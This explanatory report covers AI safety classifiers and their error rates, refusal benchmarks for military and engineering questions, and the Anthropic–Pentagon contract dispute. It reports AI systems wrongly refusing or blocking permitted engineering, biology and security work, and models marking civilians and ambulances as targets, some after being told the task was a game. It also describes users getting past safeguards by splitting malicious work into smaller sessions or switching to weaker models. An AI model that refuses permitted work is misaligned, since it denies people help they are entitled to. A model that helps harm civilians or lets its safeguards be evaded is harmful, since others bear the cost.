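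| Real-time classifiers | The request and the answer | Before or during the answer |
| Offline classifiers | Records of past exchanges | Afterward |
| Human investigators | The account's history, account data and linked accounts | Afterward, sometimes months later |

In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic said it used more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to defeat the real-time ones. An offline classifier can be slower because nobody is waiting for its result.

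The wider view matters because individual requests can hide a project's purpose. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions. Reviewers can connect these sessions only if the company has kept the records, and some business customers use services that retain no conversation data.

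A block does not in itself mean that a user violated Anthropic's policy, but it can prompt an investigation. In May 2026, a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus. The classifier appears to have blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because it was concerned about the content and a link to a military research institute. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

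Penalties range from a warning to a ban. Anthropic forbids getting around a ban with another account, so a banned engineer who follows the rules loses the tool. A ban may only briefly delay someone willing to break the rules again, as in the chikungunya case.

If a message is blocked, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests sending feedback, explaining the legitimate purpose or switching to an older model. The usage policy gives no appeal route for account penalties, but Anthropic's *Safeguards* help page lists an article on warnings and appeals.

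### The new weapons classifiers

The classifiers that Anthropic announced in September 2026, a recent extension of its safety filters, might also screen the drone-detector engineer's request. A year earlier, the filters on Sonnet 4.5 focused narrowly on CBRN weapons, as Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains.

Anthropic has published very little about the new classifiers. Its misuse report says they are designed to detect and block traffic related to "high-yield explosives and weapons development". The report counts firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs, and the systems that target and control them as conventional weapons, but it doesn't say whether the classifiers cover all of these. Neither the misuse report nor the drone study names the models that have the classifiers or gives an error rate. Anthropic argues that releasing imperfect classifiers and improving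 them is better than leaving the risk unaddressed.

Anthropic's instructions for developers list six models with safety classifiers: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The labels that explain a block include cybersecurity and biology but not weapons. A weapons block would presumably carry the label "general_harms", which covers the remaining areas of the usage policy. Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger this label.

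Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such requests under "general_harms", which suggests that it either sees more false positives there or is less sure of its measurements. But the category covers many subjects, so this is only weak evidence about errors on weapons requests in particular.

The missing list of models matters because users can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In one biology case, classifiers on the stronger models left a researcher studying bird flu with only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these two models, but Anthropic judged that they gave only limited help. Anthropic matches its chemical and biological filters to each model's abilities, and a model report from Anthropic (2026) shows broader filters on Opus 5.5 than on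 Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has not said whether its weapons classifiers are also matched to each model's abilities.

Anthropic has been more open about its nuclear classifier. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous answers. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency then supplied a list of indicators for telling weapons development apart from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was already running on Claude traffic and that early data suggested it worked well. Conventional weapons work is harder to separate from civilian work, because an airport's drone tracker may share most of its code with an interceptor's.

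TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reports that the nuclear classifier was 96% accurate in tests. Even with a similar figure for the weapons classifiers, an engineer couldn't tell how likely a block is to be a mistake, because that also depends on how rare misuse is.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real classifier. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are misuse. A classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent requests. The second column shows results for the same classifier with vetted users, who send only one misuse request in a million.

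| | General users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse requests | 100 | 1 |
| Misuse blocked | 95 | 0.95 on average |
| Misuse missed | 5 | 0.05 on average |
| Innocent requests blocked | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.94% | 0.0095% |

Among general users, the classifier stops 95 of the 100 misuse requests, but it makes 10,094 blocks in total, so only about one block in 106 is correct. Most blocks are wrong because 1% of nearly a million innocent requests is far more than 95% of 100 misuse requests. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

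A second check can greatly reduce wrongful blocks. If it cleared 90% of the innocent requests that the first check flagged and none of the misuse, about 1,000 wrongful blocks would remain, and nearly 9% of blocks would be correct. In practice, it would probably also clear some misuse.

Vetting changes the calculation more. The classifier still blocks about as many innocent requests, but it prevents less than one case of misuse per million requests. Switching it off for vetted users would let through one misuse request per million, compared with five among general users with the classifier on. These figures support loosening filters for vetted users, though Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* warns that even approved users of the company's cybersecurity program may have permitted work blocked. The calculation assumes that vetting makes misuse that rare, but stolen accounts or dishonest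 employees would make it more common.

The same arithmetic shows why a block is poor evidence against an account. If each innocent request had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Aerospace engineers can also collect clusters of flags without doing anything wrong, because their flags are not independent. An engineer who works on drone tracking sends similar requests every day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably wrongly flag many. A reviewer who assumed independence might treat five or more flags in 100 requests as a warning sign, since only about one innocent user in 290 would get that many by chance.

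### When a wrongful block is worth its cost

A filter that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Blocking a request pays when

chance of misuse × harm prevented > chance of innocence × cost of a wrongful block

In the example, about 105 of general users' flagged requests are innocent for every one that is misuse. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented per misuse request is more than about 105 times the cost of a wrongful block. If a wrongful block wastes $50 of an engineer's time, that threshold is about $5,300. For vetted users, it is about $526,000.

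Blocking a request can be justified even when misuse is extremely unlikely, if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose only one flagged request in ten million is misuse, but answering it would cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm of answering is $100 per flagged request, twice the $50 cost of a block, even though almost every block is a mistake. Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. But nobody knows the real odds, and a large enough guess about the harm can justify blocking almost anything.

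The cost of a wrongful block is also easy to underestimate. The $50 covers only an engineer's lost time, not any cost to the public. Rerouting the request to a weaker model lowers the cost because the engineer still gets an answer, but it prevents less harm than a block if the weaker model can do the same job.

The calculation should count only the harm a block would prevent, which depends on how much the model contributes and what else the user could turn to. If a weapons project would do $10 million of harm and requires 1,000 requests to a model, each contributing equally, then each request accounts for $10,000 of harm. That is enough to justify blocking requests from general users but not from vetted ones. If an open-weight model could supply half of that help, blocking a request would prevent only $5,000 of harm, which would not be enough to justify the filter for general users either.

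## What engineers report about refusals and what tests measure

To apply that calculation to aerospace work, a company would need to know how often its filters block permitted tasks and how much loss each block causes. Neither figure appears to be public. Engineers who build spacecraft, aircraft and drones have published very few accounts of refusals, and the available military benchmarks use soldiers' questions rather than engineers'. The closest evidence comes from software developers and cybersecurity staff whose AI tools stopped partway through ordinary work.

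### Reports from engineers

The complaint closest to aerospace concerns firmware, the low-level software stored on a device's chips. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an unofficial guide updated in June, collects reports from users of Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the cybersecurity safeguards blocked work on loading firmware and setting eFuses, on-chip switches that a manufacturer sets permanently, often to lock in security keys. Other users were blocked while running routine audit commands or strengthening their own software against attack. Anthropic's policy allows all of this work on equipment the user controls. Autopilots and satellite radios also need firmware, so an avionics engineer could easily hit the same block.

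Complaints also rose after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new classifier. SC Media reported that users had seen the classifier flag standard software development, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and cybersecurity teaching materials. Anthropic would permit most of this work, although some biology and security requests could fall into areas it restricts on purpose.

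In June 2026, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Fable 5's classifier reacted to the word "hello" and switched him to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, this happened on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, before the agent had read any files. Rewording the prompt could not have fixed it. An aerospace engineer with the same problem might waste hours removing words like "warhead" or "intercept" from a prompt that had nothing to do with the block.

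OpenAI's users filed at least ten similar complaints about mistaken blocks on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026, including one about software for a government.

Some blocks depend on the model version. In a Cursor forum thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, the suggested fix was to switch to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5. One participant suspected Cursor's own software rather than Claude, because the error appeared when the agent tried to ask a question or open a file.

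These reports prove that mistaken blocks happen but not how often, because people who get an answer have no reason to post about it. Even a low error rate could produce many complaints. The article on Famulare's case cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users. If a filter wrongly blocked one in 10,000 of them, at least 1,800 people would have grounds for complaint.

Accounts of successful projects have the opposite bias, because a company promoting its model or an instructor promoting a method has little reason to discuss requests that failed. Still, JPL's Mars drives and the Parsons class show that the safeguards allow at least some serious aerospace work.

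The shortage of complaints from aerospace and defense engineers has several possible explanations. Refusals may be rare in their work. Secrecy rules may keep them from posting the prompt, and a complaint is hard to assess without it. Some engineers may switch models without telling anyone, or fail to recognize a deflection as a refusal. The public record doesn't favor one explanation over the others, so the shortage of complaints isn't good evidence that the filters work well.

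### Reports from the military and from weapons projects

A Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil has given military users more access to commercial models than they had a year ago. DefenseScoop interviewed current and former defense personnel, from junior service members to senior officials, and most were unsure how far to trust the platform, including with private data. Those concerns could limit its use even if the models never refused a request.

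At least some Pentagon officials considered refusals a problem. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the Pentagon's request for this language, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation.

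The document doesn't identify the requests that officials wanted the models to accept. They could have been harmless questions about military history or requests for help choosing targets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean that a customer wants fewer mistaken refusals while keeping the justified ones.

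The Intercept also asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and it refused. The refusal was correct under OpenAI's public policy, which forbids using its models for weapons.

The best-known action against an individual weapons builder was also correct under the policy. An engineer who goes by STS 3D built a rifle system that aimed and fired on spoken commands given through ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reports that OpenAI cut off the engineer's access after a video of the rifle went viral. The model had evidently cooperated in the video, so the project was stopped by the loss of access rather than by a refusal.

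### A benchmark written by veterans

The most detailed measurements come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops and sells language models for military use. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. Its main test has 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI help. The lead question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces.

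The veterans chose realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. Because of that last criterion, a model's refusal rate on these questions is likely higher than its rate on military questions in general.

The researchers scored the replies in two steps. A program first searched each reply for wording common in refusals, such as "I can't" and "policy". If it found any, a second model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters outside the tested model.

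The public models refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of the questions and deflected between 0% and 21.3%. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
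| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

With 221 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the Claude models is far too wide to be due to chance. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and their developers have since released successors that may behave differently.

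The results don't closely follow the companies' written rules. Google's usage policy had no specific rule on weapons and Anthropic's had a detailed one, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about the same share of questions. A setting within one model can affect refusals more than the policy does. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off and 83.3% with it on.

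Counting only outright refusals can also mislead. MiniMax M2 refused fewer questions than Kimi K2 Thinking but answered less than half as many, because it deflected so often. The true deflection rates may be higher, since the scoring counts a vague reply as an answer if it contains none of the listed words. The list is long and includes everyday words such as "safe" and "legal", which should limit the error.

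FitzGerald and colleagues tried three judge models, and each pair agreed on at least 98.6% of the replies. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter little, though all three models could make the same mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand while developing the method but left a full comparison with human judgments for later.

### Were the refusals wrongful?

FitzGerald and colleagues consider every question legitimate because a soldier might need the answer. But some of the refusals may have been correct under the AI companies' own policies. A soldier with an ordinary account may lack the approval that OpenAI requires, and some questions may ask for weapons help that the policies forbid. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private, so outsiders can't check which ones the policies allow.

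The 95.2% figure for GPT-5.2 is therefore an upper limit on its wrongful refusals in this test, and the true rate could be much lower. Whether a refusal is wrongful or justified makes little difference to a general deciding whether to issue the model to troops, because the soldier gets no answer either way. But it is very important for judging whether OpenAI's safeguards work as the company intended.

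EdgeRunner also sells an alternative to the models it tested, so it benefits if they show high refusal rates. But it reported that its own military model, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost exactly the same share as gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model it is built on.

A second test in the same paper covers topics that seem more relevant to engineers. Its 1,047 questions fall into 62 categories, including aerospace systems, avionics, aeronautical engineering, radar and counter-drone measures. A model wrote the questions in response to a prompt for requests that a well-behaved assistant "should *refuse*". Some questions use invented terms or leave out facts needed for an answer. A high refusal rate could therefore mean that the tested model is behaving correctly. The paper gives one score for the whole set, not one per category.

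The third test is better evidence of how wording affects refusals. The researchers had three models write new questions related to the veterans' originals and kept the 1,500 that scored best. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate fell from 25.8% on the originals to 8.9% on the new questions, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 45.1% to 29.3%. GPT-5.2 still refused 80.5% of the new questions. The models that wrote them may have softened the requests as well as the phrasing, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

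### Military tests with few refusals

Different questions can produce almost the opposite result. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules for using force, and military ethics. One question was about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

GPT-5 Mini refused none of them, although it had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered the veterans' questions most often, refused 1.3% of these, one of the highest rates. A single "military refusal rate" for a model is therefore meaningless without a description of the questions.

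Several features of *ARMOR 2025* made refusals unlikely. The models only had to answer multiple-choice questions about what a rule permits. The researchers also reviewed the questions to remove violent content, because they wanted to test knowledge of the rules, not sensitivity to keywords. Even so, they found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. Engineers who write radar or air defense software use both terms regularly.

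Vals AI found few refusals on a military targeting task, where refusals would have been easier to defend. Its researchers built a virtual battlefield based on the war in Ukraine, saved images from almost 200 camera positions, and asked models to mark targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In a separate survey task, the models reported whether people were visible and then saw the results of strikes on the places they had reported. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although it saw an image of a strike's aftermath after 20 of its reports.

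The refusal rate depends on the counting method. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did once told it was for a game. Vals AI calls refusals uncommon across all its requests, but notes that models typically refuse to make the decision to strike.

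Vals AI tested newer models than EdgeRunner did and used images, so the two studies don't show that any one model became more permissive. But together they suggest that a high refusal rate on military questions isn't a reliable sign of strong protection. Training a model to respond cautiously to violent language may do little when a harmful task is presented as a photograph with a neutral instruction. The model could then refuse an engineer because of the words in a question, yet help someone running an attack drone.

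### Tests of harmless requests in other fields

General benchmarks of wrongful refusal mostly use harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 of them, including one about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and illegal activity. Neither has a category for engineering. A model can answer the Python question and still wrongly refuse to help tune the guidance loop of a sounding rocket, a small research rocket that carries instruments to high altitude.

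A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate in a small profession. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported that the models refused well under 1% of harmless requests. If one in 1,000 test requests came from aerospace engineers and the model refused every one of those, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Cybersecurity is the closest professional comparison, because defenders and attackers share tools and vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) examines how leading models respond to authorized defensive work and describes a tendency to refuse legitimate defenders.

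Telling the model that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) compares this result with its own findings in criminal law. That study tested small models that an organization can run on its own computers, and they refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority.

This is probably because people trying to trick a model often claim to have permission, so training may have taught models to associate such claims with misuse. If the same holds in aerospace, an engineer who opens with "I am authorized to work on this missile-warning satellite" could get less help than one who just asks about the sensor. That would conflict with Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidance for their models, which treats plausible context as a reason to help. But neither study tested engineering questions, and the legal one covered only small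 models.

### What a test for aerospace work would need

There appears to be no public benchmark of permitted aerospace and defense engineering. One could start with tasks that the usage policies clearly allow, such as the thermal design of a commercial satellite or trajectory planning for a commercial launch vehicle. Each task could have two versions, one in plain language and one with industry terms such as "kill vehicle" or "destruct command" in a context that the policies allow. The difference in refusals would show the effect of the vocabulary.

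Engineers would have to judge the replies, because a keyword search can't show whether a page of general remarks about Kalman filters answers the question. The test should also run in the products engineers use, because a coding agent sends file names and code with each request, which may trigger a classifier.

Tests also need many tasks to detect rare refusals. If a model completed 221 permitted tasks without a refusal, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that sends 500 requests in a day would get six or seven refusals. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks with no refusals. Developers could reach that number faster by sampling real traffic from aerospace customers, if the customers agreed and secrecy rules allowed it.

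### What people do after a refusal

According to the unofficial Claude Code guide, a single block can cause the filter to reject every later message in the session. The user then has to start again and give the agent its context again. The guide also explains how to request a refund for the tokens, the units of text for which Anthropic charges. For someone halfway through a long change to flight software, having to rebuild the context is probably a bigger problem than the charge for the tokens.

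Switching to an older or rival model is the easiest remedy, and forum users commonly recommend it. It works best when that model is nearly as capable. Engineers can also split a project, using a commercial model for documents and general code and a local one for anything likely to cause a refusal. There are few public examples of permitted users doing this, though the banned Chinese electronic warfare researcher had a similar arrangement. Because neither model has the whole design, both may miss an error where the parts meet.

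Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, argues that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can choose open-weight models with fewer restrictions, such as Kimi K3, while most defenders depend on commercial services with stricter safeguards. The argument applies only partly to aerospace. Hobbyists can download such models freely, but a defense contractor may need its security department's approval to install one, particularly if it comes from China.

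Open-weight models also refuse requests, because the tendency to refuse is trained into the weights that users download. In EdgeRunner's test, Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 48.9% of the veterans' questions and gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%.

Specialist defense models are supposed to solve that problem. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a model that, according to the company, matches GPT-5 on military tasks. It runs without an internet connection, which helps organizations that can't send their data to a commercial service. But the later benchmark showed that military training had barely changed the model's refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues also report that removing refusal behavior raised the model's answer rate from 3% to 69.5%, with an average loss of 2% on other military tasks, and that raising it above 90% caused much larger losses.

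They conclude that armed forces need models developed for military work from the start, which would also be good for EdgeRunner's business. They think a military model should lose only the safeguards that get in the way of a mission and keep many of the others, such as protections against harassment and the exposure of personal data.

An engineer might still gain little from such a model, because it could answer every question about a guidance system and get the engineering wrong. EdgeRunner's tests of military skill cover subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and maintenance of the C-130 transport plane, but none covers aircraft design.

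Interest in specialist suppliers has grown anyway. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defense AI companies began getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and investors. The immediate cause was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the calls suggest that the military fears depending on one supplier more than they suggest that refusals are driving it away.

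## What government contracts permit beyond the public rules

An AI company can agree with a government customer to change its public usage rules, and the changes can be large. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the US military allowed offensive cyber operations, for which an ordinary customer could lose their account. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then tried to shut the company out of defense work. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the dispute led generals to look for smaller suppliers.

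### How a government exception works

A clause in Anthropic's public usage policy lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic decides whether the limits in the contract, together with the safeguards, are enough to prevent harm. The clause covers "certain governmental customers" and doesn't mention the companies that build equipment for them.

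Anthropic described its first exceptions in June 2024. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design and use, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

The military's terms later became much looser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

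A looser contract doesn't by itself reduce a model's refusals. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts even though the work was legitimate. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

Models built for government use are meant to avoid refusing or blocking legitimate work. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. When Anthropic announced the models, it said they refuse less often when working with classified material. Claude Gov also lacks the commercial version's ability to block a request in real time. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. An engineer using Claude Gov would therefore not run into the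 wrongful blocks that commercial classifiers cause, although the model itself could still decline a request.

The same design left Anthropic with little power to enforce its two remaining limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow the contract's limits.

### The demand for any lawful use

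The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not settle what the military could do with the models. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Under the "any lawful use" standard, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier's own rules add no further limits. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December 2025 to March 2026. During these negotiations, on January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

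Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, a promise to follow the law would not stop it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he said today's models were not reliable enough. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic was therefore willing to help one customer with research that its public policy would forbid almost everyone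 else to do with Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

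### The designation and the two lawsuits

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March, the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws. Section 3252 lets it exclude a supplier from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage those systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, separately lets it exclude risky products from its purchases. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in California and the second in the appeals court in Washington, DC.

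The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

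In the lawsuit, Anthropic responded to the fear of a remote shutdown with evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model doesn't change, and that the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Michael also weakened his own case on March 4, the day after the formal designation, when he wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here".

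On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The court did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and neither side disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

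In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25, the court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

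The two rulings concern different laws, so the second did not overturn the first, but their views of the facts are hard to reconcile. The California court saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, while the majority in Washington considered that suspicion reasonable.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though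 three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

### What happened to contractors using Claude

Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further than either law. Read literally, it would have stopped a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude to write its marketing material. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that the secretary had no power to impose such a ban and that a Section 3252 designation could affect only work on Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no law supported the wider ban.

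By then the announcement had already done damage. Trade associations told the California court that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that nobody had explained what to do about products already containing work done with Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The App Association (2026) argued in a brief to the appeals court that the ban would heavily burden small companies that supply software to the government.

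Civilian agencies reacted quickly too. NASA cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, less than three months after using Claude to plan the Perseverance drives. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. In April, NASA was among the agencies starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the California court.

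Contractors needed to know whether the designation covered only products that contain Claude or also products built with Claude's help. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* describes both arrangements. A company may connect a Claude model to its own product, or its engineers may use their Claude subscription to write, test and fix code. A drone maker could use Claude for coding without delivering any part of Claude to the customer.

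Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department told the court the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. Contractors could also use Claude freely for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could still decide, under some other authority, that it didn't want its contractors using Claude as a tool.

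The California court blocked that designation in March. According to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then allowed government employees and contractors to continue using Claude.

The Justice Department's assurances don't settle what contractors may do now, because they concerned Section 3252 and the designation still in force rests on Section 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the risk of integrating Claude into the Pentagon's information systems, "by the Department or its contractors". That wording clearly describes a military planning system that runs on Claude, but it fits less well with an engineer who asks Claude to debug a simulation on a company laptop. An individual contract may contain a stricter rule, and many contractors will probably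 avoid the question by using another model.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. According to OpenAI, the agreement bars the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these limits resemble those that Anthropic had refused to give up. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

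The contract wording that OpenAI published is more conditional than the summary. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but says the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban the weapons. Where no rule requires human control, the published clause doesn't forbid the system from independently directing them, although the red line in the summary does.

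| | Anthropic's military terms, January 2026 | OpenAI's agreement, February–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broader than the public policy, with specific limits | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare barred | Barred where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance at home | Mass surveillance of Americans barred | Intentional surveillance of US persons barred, consistent with applicable law |
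| Technical controls | Model training, plus a monitor that can't block anything | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Where the model runs | Pentagon or contractor systems beyond Anthropic's reach | Cloud only, not on drones or other devices |
| Company staff | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Engineers and researchers with security clearances |

OpenAI's case rests largely on its technical controls. It keeps full discretion over the training and filters, runs the models only in the cloud, and has staff with security clearances who work with the government. It says these controls let it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. It also criticizes other labs for relying on usage policies after weakening their safeguards. The court record partly supports that criticism, since Claude Gov's monitor could not stop anything.

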